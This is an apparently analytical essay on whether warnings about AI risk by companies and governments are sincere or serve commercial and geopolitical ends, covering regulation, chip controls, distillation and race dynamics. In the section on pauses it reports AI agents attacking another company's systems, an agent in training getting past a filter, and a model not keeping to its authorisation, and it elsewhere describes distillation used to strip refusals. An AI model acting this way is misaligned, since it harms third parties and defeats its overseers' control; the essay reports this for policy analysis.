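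Experts on AI policy described roughly this in early 2024 to Wei, Ezell and colleagues, in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*. The researchers held 17 interviews with congressional staff, academics and people from think tanks and foundations, none of whom worked for a company that develops general-purpose AI. Most of the interviewees feared that the industry would obtain weak regulation or none. Only three discussed the use of AI policy to affect competition, and two of them doubted that it was happening. One said that regulatory barriers to entry don't matter when a single training run costs a billion dollars. The other said that companies had no business to protect because they had not yet commercialised their products, a reason that no longer applies.

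The experts were a small sample, and the researchers chose them partly for convenience. But lobbying records suggest that the pressure came from industry. Wei and colleagues cite a count by Cheng and Tanglis, in which the number of lobbyists working on AI in the United States rose by 120 per cent between 2022 and 2023, and industry had hired 85 per cent of them. Wei and colleagues add that many companies that support regulation in public are much less supportive in private, and that trade associations generally lobby against any rules for general-purpose AI.

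Later work on large companies supports the same conclusion. *Big AI’s Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026), as summarised in the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how ‘Big AI’ influences AI laws and oversight*, suggests that these companies have resisted regulation and its enforcement, including by retaliating against whistleblowers, researchers and lawmakers. Even *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which opposes a central AI regulator, finds that technology companies have been "remarkably unlikely" in recent decades to lobby for rules that keep competitors out. It expects teachers, lawyers, doctors and banks to pressure an AI regulator too, since AI threatens their incomes.

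Capture may still be likely. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that AI is especially prone to it, because the technology changes fast, regulators know less than the companies, and a few companies hold most of the resources. But capture can produce lax rules as easily as strict ones. Wei and colleagues define it as a policy against the public interest that results from industry influence, so showing that a company asked for a law is not enough to establish capture.

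California's SB 1047 shows how companies behaved in 2024 when legislators took their warnings seriously. The bill would have made developers of the most expensive models take precautions against catastrophe. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, although OpenAI's Sam Altman and the head of Google DeepMind had signed the statement on extinction a year earlier. Anthropic asked for changes and then said that the benefits probably outweighed the costs. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill. Swoboda and colleagues note that he worried it would burden California's AI companies and ignore the risks of smaller models.

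In 2025 Anthropic endorsed a lighter bill, SB 53, saying it offered "a solid path" towards thoughtful governance. Newsom signed it. The law's main duties apply only to frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million, which must publish how they handle catastrophic risks.

That exemption weakens Sacks's charge, because SB 53 spares most of the start-ups he wanted to protect. He had a better case about state regulation in general. The R Street Institute counts more than 1,500 AI bills introduced in state legislatures in a year, and a small company has to read a law to find out whether it is exempt.

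Anthropic's support for SB 53 is also poor evidence of its sincerity. Anthropic had published its own safety policy in 2023, so the law mostly required what it already did. One interviewee told Wei and colleagues that large companies may want to turn their existing practices into law, which adds little burden for them and forces competitors to meet the same standard. Support for a rule that burdened Anthropic more than its competitors would be stronger evidence of sincerity.

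### Did anyone slow down?

Ma Jihua told Global Times on 16 September that "no company will actually slow down" and that "they all want others to slow down while they keep running."

By then OpenAI had paused some of its work. In August, after its agents attacked Hugging Face, it paused some training of its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, according to its own account, *Path to Astra*. It stopped more work in September, when an agent in training got past a filter and questioned an outside chatbot. On 28 September Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the October release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do.

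These decisions contradict the literal prediction. OpenAI gave up time and probably sales, while its competitors did not have to. A company that warned of danger only to hold back its competitors would not have made these decisions.

Ma could reasonably reply that two weeks is not much of a slowdown, and that OpenAI began to release GPT-6 Astra in early September, days after restarting its biggest run. OpenAI also had ordinary reasons to stop, whatever it believed about extinction. Its agents had just broken into another company's systems, so it had to think about lawsuits, customers and regulators.

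The pauses are therefore good evidence that OpenAI took some immediate dangers seriously. They are much weaker evidence about whether its executives believe the gravest forecasts, and weaker still about Amodei, who runs a different company. A better test of Ma's view would be a long, costly pause not prompted by an accident, especially if competitors kept going. Amodei has not promised such a pause but has asked for a coordinated slowdown, which a sincere executive and a calculating one could both prefer to stopping alone.

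A sale of Anthropic's shares to the public would also be hard to interpret. Investors might pay more for a technology they thought could transform the world, but less for a company whose chief executive wants its products to improve more slowly.

### People who profit from the opposite message

Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, has accused others of profiting from fear. At a Goldman Sachs conference two days before Amodei's essay appeared, he suggested that panic about cybersecurity was helping companies to sell things. According to Zhou, he asked whether there was any better way to stimulate demand than "manufacturing a problem". On 14 September, Trump telephoned Huang while he was on stage at another conference and called the alarm a hoax. Huang thanked him for seeing through the trick.

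Nvidia had just reported quarterly revenue of $96.2 billion, $89 billion of it from data centres. It sells to nearly every company competing in AI, so it would lose sales if they all slowed down. Huang thinks fear sells products, while Baker thinks it drives business away. Fear could do both, for example by raising sales of security software and turning a town against a data centre, but their disagreement shows how hard it is to tell whether a warning is even profitable.

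Meta's message also suited its interests, since it released open models and stood to lose from rules that suit closed ones. Nick Clegg, then its president of global affairs, argued in 2024 that the current problems of AI deserved full attention and that many predictions about future capabilities were speculative. Wei and colleagues question whether some corporate accusations of regulatory capture are sincere, and cite LeCun and the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen among their examples. Ignoring Amodei because he sells models would, by the same reasoning, mean ignoring Huang, who sells chips.

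Critics have a stronger case when they point to the money that connects the companies with the people who assess them. Zhou, drawing on research by the technology writer Kevin Bass, notes that Dustin Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn took part in Anthropic's 2021 funding round. Moskovitz's fortune also supports Coefficient Giving, a large funder of research on AI risk. In 2017, when it was called Open Philanthropy, Coefficient Giving gave OpenAI $30 million.

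Anthropic has hired the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate its models. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years, and Anthropic will pay Accenture directly. Accenture makes its money by helping businesses and governments use AI. Credit-rating agencies had a similar conflict of interest before the 2008 financial crisis, when they were paid by the banks whose securities they rated. The R Street Institute names rating agencies as a model for private governance of AI but does not address that conflict.

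These ties are a reason to want evaluators who do not depend on the companies. They are weaker evidence that anyone invented the danger, because a rich man who fears AI might both fund research on its risks and invest in the company he thinks most careful. Commercial interest may explain why companies repeat the idea, but the idea is older than their business. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good described machines that improve themselves, and Nick Bostrom published his book on superintelligence in 2014, seven years before that funding round.

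Some people have given up jobs to warn about AI. According to Swoboda and colleagues, Geoffrey Hinton, an AI pioneer, left Google in 2023 mainly so that he could criticise technology companies freely.

| What happened | If companies warn mainly for profit | If they warn sincerely | Does it help to decide? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most large companies fought SB 1047 | Surprising if they wanted strict rules, expected if they wanted only a good reputation | Surprising, unless they thought the bill a bad one | Yes, against the simple capture story |
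| Anthropic endorsed SB 53 | Expected, since the law asked for little that was new to it | Expected | No |
| OpenAI shelved a model | Surprising, unless a release would have cost it more | Expected | A little |
| Huang dismissed the warnings | Expected, since Nvidia loses from a slowdown | Possible if he honestly disagrees | No |
| Hinton left Google to speak | Surprising | Expected | Yes, but only about Hinton |

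Many leaders of AI companies probably think the danger from AI is real and prefer remedies that suit their own companies. The evidence does not support the claim that the companies made up the danger, or that they generally use it to obtain strict rules. A government should therefore be more suspicious of a company's proposed rule than of its warning. It can ask who would pay for the rule, who would be exempt, and whether another rule would reduce the danger as much without helping the company that proposed it.

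### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

The claim that Gebru and *Nature* cared about most, that talk of existential risk distracts from the real harm AI causes today, has had the most careful tests. Swoboda and colleagues turn it into an argument with two premises. The first is that such talk has four effects: it increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates while they ask to regulate themselves, helps companies frame public discussion around future risks, and leads politicians to legislate for future systems. The second is that if the talk has these effects, it distracts from the present harm.

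They then ask whether each effect has occurred, whether talk of extinction caused it, and whether it would distract anyone.

- *Investment* has certainly grown. Funding for generative AI rose almost eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion. But the success of ChatGPT explains both the money and the worry more simply, and investment can also pay for work on present problems.
- *Executives* are prominent, but academics, politicians and members of civil society also signed the statement on extinction. Executives have long had influence in other industries without predicting the end of the world.
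- *Companies' framing* is less consistent than critics suggest. When Google's Gemini produced biased and historically inaccurate images, its chief executive called them unacceptable and took the feature offline. Spreading fear of the future would also be risky for a company, since it might bring on regulation now.
- *Politicians* have not neglected the present. Newsom vetoed SB 1047 but signed several bills on deepfakes and other fake content, and President Joe Biden's executive order on AI dealt with bias, fraud and lost jobs.

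They dispute the second premise, arguing that attention is not always fixed and that concern about one risk can spread to others. They admit that some trade-offs are real. For example, someone worried about present harm might spend money removing bias from training data, which someone worried about extinction might think useless.

Their answer on investment is convincing, but some of their other evidence is weak. To show that OpenAI does not use future risks as a distraction, they cite a complaint that it stopped employees from reporting safety problems to regulators. A company could do that and still talk publicly about dangers years away. Their Californian example is also dated, since Newsom later signed SB 53, a law about catastrophic risk. Risto Uuk, a co-author, works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigned for a pause in AI development, so readers have reason to check the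 arguments rather than rely on the authors' neutrality. Also, an argument's conclusion may be true even if the argument lacks support.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested part of the conclusion directly in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three online survey experiments in 2024 with 10,800 participants. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans.

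The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups. One read five headlines and opening texts about existential risk, another read about immediate harms, a third read about benefits, and a control group read nothing. They had used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that differences in tone would not affect the answers. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the later studies, they also rated how likely each outcome was within ten years and how much it would matter.

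Reading about existential risk raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. Their ratings of its capacity to cause immediate harm also rose, by 0.18 points in the first study and by a smaller amount in the third that could have been due to chance. In every group in the third study, people thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

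One result did suggest distraction. In the second study, people who had read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. Hoes and Gilardi were testing many hypotheses at once, so some striking results were likely to arise by chance. After they corrected for this, the result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The larger third study found a small difference in the other direction that was indistinguishable from zero.

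The experiments are good evidence that a few alarming headlines do not make readers forget about bias and job losses. They don't show what happens after years of such headlines, and surveys of people's worries don't measure how much attention a parliament gives each issue. Newspapers have limited front-page space, and a committee that spends a day on superintelligence cannot spend that day on facial recognition. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly argues that the findings weigh against distraction in individuals but leave open its effect on institutions, funding and regulatory attention. It cites an argument by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential governance agendas can make documented harms less visible.

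Wei and colleagues' interviews suggest that companies try to steer institutions. Experts named agenda-setting as a channel of industry influence in 15 of the 17 interviews, more than any other channel. But the distractions they described seldom involved extinction. One said that a heavy focus on generated text and images let police, military and surveillance uses of AI escape notice. Others said that companies cited an arms race with China to argue against regulation, which is almost the opposite of asking everyone to slow down.

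Spending would be a more direct test of whether concern about extinction displaces other work. Zhou reports that one funder, Coefficient Giving, increased its grants for technical AI safety from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025. To show distraction, a critic would also need to show that funding for work on present harms fell, or would have grown faster without the competition.

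## Do warnings about AI serve one state against another?

The strategic version of the motive claim is that a leading state talks about safety in order to deny its rival chips, models and a say in how AI is governed. The United States does restrict China's access to chips and models, but its officials seldom justify this by the danger that people will lose control of AI. They cite military threats, theft and American leadership, and are fairly open about wanting to win. The charge of a hidden motive is more plausible against people who ask for the same restrictions in the name of humanity's safety, as Amodei did in part of his essay.

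### How an issue becomes a question of survival

Scholars of international relations use the term *securitisation* for presenting an issue as a threat to survival so that exceptional measures become acceptable. Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out the theory in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998). In their account, a speaker claims that something, most often a state or a nation, will not survive unless people act at once. If an audience accepts the claim, the speaker can take a measure that ordinary politics would not allow.

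Suppose a finance minister announces on a Friday that a bank run will ruin the country by Monday, and closes every bank without asking parliament. The minister is the speaker, the country's economy is the threatened object, and the closure is the exceptional measure. Parliament and the public are the audience. If they reject the warning and make the banks reopen, the announcement was only what Buzan and his co-authors call a *securitising move*.

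The theory concerns what people achieve by calling something a threat, so it leaves open whether the threat is real. Buzan and his co-authors generally preferred to keep issues in ordinary politics, because an emergency cuts debate short, but they did not think every emergency was invented.

Chinese critics usually mean something stronger, namely that policymakers are treating commercial and technical matters as questions of security. Fudan University's *America’s “Adversarial Distillation” Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) accuses American policymakers of this and calls it "pan-securitization". The accusation makes sense only if some matters really are questions of security, so anyone who makes it has to show that the matter in dispute is not one of them.

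### Humanity's survival and America's

The theory separates the warning that AI endangers everyone from the warning that a Chinese lead endangers the United States.

| | "AI endangers humanity" | "A Chinese lead endangers the United States" |
|---|---|---|
| Speaker | Researchers and some heads of AI companies | American officials, members of Congress and some heads of AI companies |
| Threatened object | Everyone, including people in China | American security, prosperity and independence |
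| Audience | Every government whose companies build frontier AI | Congress, the president and allied governments |
| Exceptional measure | Slowing down a profitable technology and letting outsiders inspect it | Denying chips and models to companies because they are Chinese |
| China's government | Part of the audience | The source of the threat |

One example of the warning about China came from Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state for economic affairs, who told a congressional committee, "I came here to speak to you about survival," according to New India Abroad's *US pushes Pax Silica in AI era pivot*. He said that America and its partners stood at their most consequential crossroads in a century, and that the question was who would control the industries that make AI possible and who would have to depend on them. He proposed a coalition of friendly countries.

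If a Chinese company builds a powerful model that is perfectly safe, someone who accepts the warning about humanity should be pleased, but someone who accepts Helberg's warning should be alarmed because the model makes China stronger. The two warnings also lead to different policies, because limits on everyone need China's agreement, while Washington can restrict China without it.

The warning about China has been more successful in Washington than the warning about a danger to all humanity. In April 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a package of export control bills by wide margins, as Fudan University's article records. Neither the American nor the Chinese government has made its companies slow frontier development. This fits an observation by Buzan and his co-authors that people most readily accept emergency measures on behalf of a limited group, such as a nation with a rival,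 and that humanity as a whole seldom inspires the same loyalty.

People worried about humanity have a reason to talk about rivalry between states, since politicians respond to it, while people worried about China have a reason to talk about humanity, since that sounds less selfish. A critic can check whether the proposed measure matches the stated danger. A speaker who says that everyone is in danger, but asks only for restrictions on one country, has to explain how those restrictions protect everyone.

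Such an explanation is more credible if the state would lift the restriction once its rival accepted the same safeguards as the state's own companies, and if it would impose the restriction on an ally that took the same risks.

### Chip controls

The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since October 2022. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which writes the rules, later described these chips as "critical for military advantage". On 16 November 2026 it extended the controls to computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that a supplier now needs a licence if it knows its chips are going to a data centre that provides more than a certain amount of computing power to a company headquartered in China or another country under an American arms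 embargo. The limit is roughly the power of 330 of Nvidia's more advanced chips, according to VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips*.

American officials have given several safety reasons for such controls, mostly about misuse. In May 2025 BIS warned that training models for Chinese companies might support weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence, as Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* reports. The Biden administration had cited cyberattacks and human rights abuses that January when it introduced a rule to ration chips among most of the world's countries, according to Hughes Hubbard & Reed's *Navigating New US AI Controls* (2025). BIS never enforced that rule and has now rescinded it. Someone who fears loss of control could add that fewer chips mean fewer developers able to build a dangerous system.

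The competitive reason is that Chinese companies with fewer chips will find it harder to catch up. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, welcomed the November rule as a way to protect America's leadership in the race for superintelligence, VOA reports. According to NDTV Profit's *China Threatens Countermeasures After US Shuts Its 'Rent-A-Chip' Loophole*, BIS wanted the world to adopt American technology for legitimate commercial purposes and wanted to prevent uses of computing power that threaten national security, but it did not list preventing loss of control as an aim.

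The details of the rule also suggest that loss of control was not the main concern. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the need for a licence depends on who the final customer is. The rule would cover a Chinese company even if it let outsiders test all its models, but not an American company that tested nothing. In five countries where BIS thinks smuggling is likely, including Malaysia and Singapore, companies with American headquarters are exempt from the new licence requirement and only have to report their shipments.

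That does not show that the purpose is commercial, because a government worried that the Chinese army will use the chips would also care who the customer is, whatever safety tests the customer has passed. NDTV Profit reports that the rule exempts certain recommendation systems used by online shops and social media. BIS would have had little reason to exempt these systems if it wanted only to harm Chinese business, though it may have wanted to protect the foreign data centres that earn money from them.

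Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026) explains that BIS will review licence applications case by case, so it could still take safety into account. Granting licences to Chinese companies that accepted outside testing and proved they had no military customers would be good evidence of a safety purpose. Refusing such companies would be weaker evidence of a competitive purpose, since BIS might have no way to check their claims.

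The rule is a mild example of an exceptional measure. BIS had advised that renting out computing power fell outside its export rules, and had supported a bill to change the law, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). In November it acted while the bill was still pending. The rule was to take effect on publication, with 60 days for public comment afterwards.

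Domestic politics may explain the timing better than safety or strategy. Rush Doshi, who worked on China in the Biden White House, said the controversy surrounding Jensen Huang had driven the decision. Huang had resigned as head of Nvidia the week before.

China's government rejected the security reasoning. Foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that Washington "keeps overstretching the concept of national security" and suppresses China's high-tech industries without good reason, according to Global Times' *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China’s access to AI chips*.

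### Distillation

AI companies made the first accusations about distillation. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of sending its model Claude 16 million queries from about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, according to Defense One (2026). In September the NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese companies of similar campaigns and said the Chinese government probably knew about them (*China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*, 2026).

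Michael Kratsios gave the safety reason in a White House memo in April, writing that distillation lets foreign companies "deliberately strip security protocols from the resulting models", according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology*. The danger is plausible because a company that distills a model trains a new one on its answers and can choose which answers to include. It might include a million examples of good code and leave out every refusal to write malicious software. The new model would then have much of the original's coding skill but be much less likely to refuse such requests.

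Kratsios also complained that distillation undoes the mechanisms that keep models "ideologically neutral and truth-seeking". This complaint is about politics and has little to do with catastrophic risk.

The competitive reason is stronger still, because a frontier model can cost billions of dollars to train, and a rival who can cheaply copy some of its skills makes that investment less profitable. The three agencies wrote of a threat to "U.S. technological leadership". The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies exploiting AI models* (2026) reports that the White House wants America to prevail in AI to set global standards and gain economic and military benefits.

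The agencies' advice protects the American lead in AI better than it serves safety. They recommend that American companies "subtly alter responses" when they suspect malicious distillation, so that the copied answers are less useful. This may protect the American lead, but it doesn't make a Chinese model refuse dangerous requests, and training on deliberately worsened answers could make that model less reliable.

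A policy aimed at missing safeguards would instead require every developer who distils a model, in any country, to show that the new model still refuses dangerous requests. Chinese companies that did so would have answered Kratsios's safety complaint, but the complaint about leadership would remain. A complaint about property would also remain, and it can be fair even if nobody is in danger, because the Chinese companies allegedly used false accounts and broke the terms under which American companies sell access.

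Distillation is a standard technique, and Chinese officials have defended it as one. *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, notes that distillation is not illegal and that developers elsewhere use it too. At talks in Chengdu in July, Chinese officials said they were open to acting against theft of intellectual property but made no concrete commitments.

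Fudan University's article accuses Americans of a double standard, but its evidence is mixed. It notes that researchers at Stanford and Berkeley trained the models Alpaca and Vicuna on data from OpenAI's GPT models. These are fair comparisons for the technique, but not for the alleged use of thousands of false accounts. The article also complains that the American coding company Cursor built a product on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Moonshot had published that model for others to download and build on, so Cursor did not need to extract anything in secret.

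The article's best evidence concerns the Frontier Model Forum, which American AI companies founded in 2023 to advance safety research. Citing Bloomberg, the article reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google now use the forum to share information about distillation and hold back Chinese competitors. Anthropic also used its accusation of distillation to argue for chip controls. Companies can have good reasons for both, but a Chinese official who sees a safety forum used to protect American companies' commercial interests will find it harder to believe the forum's next warning.

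### Pax Silica

*Pax Silica* is an American-led coalition of countries that supply what AI needs, from minerals and energy to chips. It began in December 2025 and had 26 signatories by November 2026, according to The Standard's *Handshakes and the ‘Silicon Curtain’*. In its founding text, the *Pax Silica Declaration*, the members called trustworthy AI systems essential to their security and prosperity.

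On 15 November the United States and nine partners, including Britain, Japan, India and South Korea, signed the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity. Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026) reproduces it. The signatories agreed that they should together protect the sensitive technologies that go into AI, and critical infrastructure such as ports, power supplies and communications. They also resolved to set up working groups, and the State Department proposed one on the security and resilience of AI.

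The signatories came closest to giving a safety reason when they raised the concern that someone might steal or misuse sensitive technology, or that an attack might disrupt essential services. They did not mention loss of control. They wrote that economic security is fundamental to national security, and that leadership in strategic technologies is critically important to it.

Pax Silica's competitive purpose is public. At the launch, the State Department said it did not mean to isolate anyone and wanted to help its partners stay competitive and prosper, according to LatestLY's *US forms Pax Silica with allies*. The declaration doesn't name China, but UDN's report on Helberg's interview with the Financial Times describes the agreement as help in meeting the challenges that China poses. The Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump’s ‘Pax Silica’ needs to succeed* (2026) also describes the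 aim as competing with China.

The signatories of the Pax Silica declaration call themselves "aligned partners" and offer no safety standard by which an outsider could qualify, so it would make little sense to ask whether Washington would admit China in return for better safety tests. The declaration is poor evidence for the charge that Washington uses warnings about AI as a cover, because it contains almost no such warnings.

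China objected to the exclusion. When asked about the declaration on 16 November, foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning called AI "a shared asset of humanity" and said countries should not draw lines "along ideological differences" or form "exclusive groupings". Sean Tseng reported her answer for The Epoch Times, a newspaper hostile to the Chinese government.

Pax Silica is less exclusive than she implied. The Standard notes that the declaration is not binding, and that Kazakhstan belongs to both Pax Silica and WAICO, China's AI organisation. Days after signing the declaration, Australia agreed to a dialogue with China on AI safety and governance.

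The claim that Washington has tried to weaken the competing organisations has better support. In August the Chinese foreign ministry was asked about reports that the American government planned to write to countries that had signed one of its AI statements and warn them not to join initiatives with incompatible requirements. *China says nations free to choose AI models* (Sajid, 2026) quotes Lin Jian's reply that China opposes "forcing countries to take sides". If Washington sent such a letter, it wanted to limit the influence of forums in which China has a large say.

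But the United States has also continued to include China in talks on safety. According to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026), Scott Bessent planned to use the Shenzhen meeting to discuss how the two governments could warn each other of safety problems and share ways of testing advanced systems. A government that used safety only as an excuse to exclude China would not need such talks, except for show.

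### The story of a race

In a speech at the Hudson Institute, Helberg described the competition as three races. He said America should produce the best technology, make its systems the world's default, and secure its supply chains, but he did not include making AI safe among the races.

In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, both then at Cambridge, distinguished the dangers of talking about an AI race from those of running one and of somebody winning it. They argued that talk alone can do harm because it makes people see caution as delay and foreign colleagues as opponents. An actual race tempts developers to skip safety work and makes conflict more likely, and a victory could give one group too much power. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh wanted researchers and governments to describe AI as a shared project rather than a race.

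Their paper predates ChatGPT and the chip controls. Ó hÉigeartaigh returned to the subject in 2025 with *The Most Dangerous Fiction*. He questioned the story that the United States and China are racing to build a superintelligence that would give the winner a decisive advantage, and argued that it went beyond the evidence about China's aims. He feared that the story could come true if enough people acted on it.

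American and Chinese companies compete in AI, and the best Chinese models have come close to the American ones. But ordinary competition needn't produce a permanent winner, and car makers have competed for over a century without one. A race to superintelligence would be different, because the first to arrive might be able to stop everyone else. The case for taking great risks depends on the possibility of such a decisive win, and Beijing's policy of spreading AI through its industries is weak evidence that China is pursuing one. China's leaders might, however, have secret plans, or might change their minds once they think America is racing.

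The story also suits governments and companies at home. Reis (2025), in *AI Workers, Geopolitics, and Algorithmic Collective Action*, argues that states often gain more by relying on powerful companies than by constraining them, since strong companies increase national power. She adds that AI companies increasingly call their platforms "democratic" without defining the word. An American company that presents itself as the democratic side in a race gives its government a reason to help it and regulate it lightly.

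Sun Chenghao, who studies international security at Tsinghua University, objects to mixing AI safety with the pursuit of national advantage. When a proposal mixes the two, a Chinese negotiator cannot easily tell which parts would also protect China, even if the proposal is sincere. A limit on training, for example, might prevent an accident or might lock in an American lead.

### The case for staying ahead

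Defenders of American controls can accept much of this and still have a good case. They argue that an American lead allows time for caution, that controls give Washington something to bargain with, and that a lead by an authoritarian state is dangerous in itself.

A developer whose rival is two weeks behind will hesitate to spend three months on tests. A developer with a year's lead can afford them. But time spent on caution uses up the lead, and a government may want to keep some of it for military reasons:

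time available for caution = length of the lead − part of the lead the government insists on keeping

Suppose, with invented figures, that America is twelve months ahead and its generals want to stay at least nine months ahead. That leaves three months for extra safety work. If chip controls lengthen the lead to eighteen months, nine months are available. But the controls don't require anyone to use that time for safety, and a government that insists on keeping all eighteen months gains no time for it. Because the White House opposes a slowdown, it has not promised to use any of the lead for safety work, and those who support the controls for safety reasons should ask it to do so.

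According to the bargaining argument, China will accept limits on frontier AI only if it gets something in return, and it most wants chips. Chips give Washington leverage only if it is willing to sell them. Defenders who value the export controls as leverage should therefore say which safeguards would get the controls lifted.

Bessent's threat over distillation was conditional. He wrote in July that sanctions would be "on the table" when Chinese companies crossed the line into theft, so a company could avoid them by not crossing it. China has leverage too. It is the main refiner of 19 out of 20 strategic minerals, according to International Energy Agency figures cited by The Standard, and the United States was asking for more rare earths before the Shenzhen summit. American leverage may be shrinking if distillation lets Chinese developers make do with fewer chips, as the Reuters report suggests.

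The argument about authoritarian power is the strongest of the three. If China's Communist Party leadership had much better AI than anyone else, it could watch its citizens more closely and put more pressure on its neighbours, without free elections or independent courts to stop it. Safety testing does not remove this danger, because it arises even when AI does exactly what its owners ask. The argument does not depend on hostility towards Chinese people, who would be the first to suffer.

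Someone who fears both an accident and domination by an authoritarian state has to weigh one against the other. A simple estimate treats a bad outcome as either an accident, or no accident followed by domination:

chance of a bad outcome = chance of an accident + (1 − chance of an accident) × chance of domination

Suppose, to use invented figures, that a cautious policy leaves a 5 per cent chance of an accident and a 20 per cent chance of domination, while racing makes these 15 and 10 per cent. If the two risks are independent, the chance of at least one is 24 per cent with caution and 23.5 per cent with racing, which is almost the same. Reasonable people can therefore disagree about which to choose. Someone who thinks an accident could kill everyone, but that people might one day overthrow a dictatorship, would choose caution, while someone who thinks racing adds little to the chance of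 an accident would choose to race.

Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh's concern about a winner applies to democracies as well. An American president with unrivalled AI might be hard to hold to account, although elections, courts and a free press would give Americans better means of trying. The argument about authoritarian power supports keeping China from gaining a decisive lead, but it does not show that the United States needs one or that every restriction on Chinese business makes the world safer.

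### Beijing also gains from its answer

The Chinese government has an interest in calling American warnings a pretext, because foreign governments that believe it will trust American controls less and feel freer to buy Chinese AI. Asked in July about cooperation on open-source AI, Foreign Ministry spokesperson Mao Ning said that DeepSeek and Qwen had made AI "more accessible and affordable" (China's Foreign Ministry, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning’s Regular Press Conference on July 9, 2026*, 2026). A week later, a journalist from the state broadcaster CCTV raised the Economist's claim that China's open-source AI is a trap. Lin Jian, another spokesperson, replied that China opposes "conducting technological blockade" but did not discuss whether the models were risky (China's Foreign Ministry, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian’s Regular Press Conference on July 16, 2026*, 2026).

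The ministry also uses the same words to object to very different restrictions. When the United States banned imports of humanoid robots in July, Mao said that Washington was "overstretching the concept of national security", according to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning’s Regular Press Conference on July 29, 2026* (2026). Guo used the same phrase about chips in November. Both complaints may be justified, but a ministry that would say this about almost any American restriction gives listeners little help in deciding which restrictions have a real security purpose.

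Beijing is trying to *desecuritise* chips and models, Buzan and his co-authors' term for returning them to ordinary trade. But it does not always treat them that way itself. The commerce ministry threatened countermeasures against the November rule to safeguard China's "national sovereignty, security and development interests", according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). The ministry named a threatened object and announced a measure to protect it, much as Helberg did in Congress. Chinese objections would carry more weight if the ministry sometimes conceded that an American restriction reduced a real danger, or offered to accept the same restriction on Chinese companies.

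## Does alarm about AI make international agreement harder?

So far, warnings about AI have not stopped governments from talking. China and the United States both signed a declaration on AI risk within six months of the 2023 statement on extinction. In 2026 they agreed on a channel for AI incidents eleven days after Guo Jiakun said threat narratives disrupt governance. Neither agreement commits anyone to much. A warning can still make agreement harder if it comes with demands on only one side.

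### How a warning can bring rivals together or push them apart

Rivals sometimes cooperate because the same danger threatens both. A *security dilemma* arises when the steps one state takes to protect itself make another state less safe, so that both arm even if neither wants a war. In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), the political scientist Robert Jervis argued that states are more likely to cooperate when they gain more from mutual restraint, lose more if nobody shows restraint, and have less to gain by exploiting the other side or to lose by being exploited. Each also has to expect the other to cooperate. A believable warning about losing control of AI makes states expect to lose more if everyone races, so by Jervis's argument it should make cooperation more likely.

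Jervis also thought that much depends on whether states can tell defence from attack. Forts are useful only for defence, while tanks can also be used to attack. AI is more like tanks, because a model that finds weaknesses in its owner's networks can also find them in a rival's. The Chinese government therefore cannot easily tell whether the United States is keeping its lead in AI out of caution or for power.

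A government that distrusts whoever is warning about AI may discount the warning. It may also treat the warning as the first step in an attempt to hold the country back, and expect less cooperation on everything else.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Two states each choose whether to race or to pace. If both pace, each gets a benefit of 3. If only one races, it gets 5 and the other gets 1. If both race, each gets 2, since both spend heavily and neither pulls ahead.

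A catastrophe would cost each state 100, whoever caused it. Its probability is *p* if both race, half of *p* if only one does, and zero if both pace. Subtracting the expected cost of a catastrophe gives these payoffs for either state, with *p* written as a fraction (2 per cent is 0.02):

| | The rival paces | The rival races |
|---|---|---|
| This state paces | 3 | 1 − 50*p* |
| This state races | 5 − 50*p* | 2 − 100*p* |

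If the rival paces, a state does better by racing when 5 − 50*p* is more than 3, that is, when *p* is below 4 per cent. If the rival races, a state does better by racing when 2 − 100*p* is more than 1 − 50*p*, that is, when *p* is below 2 per cent. A state's best choice therefore depends on how dangerous it thinks racing is.

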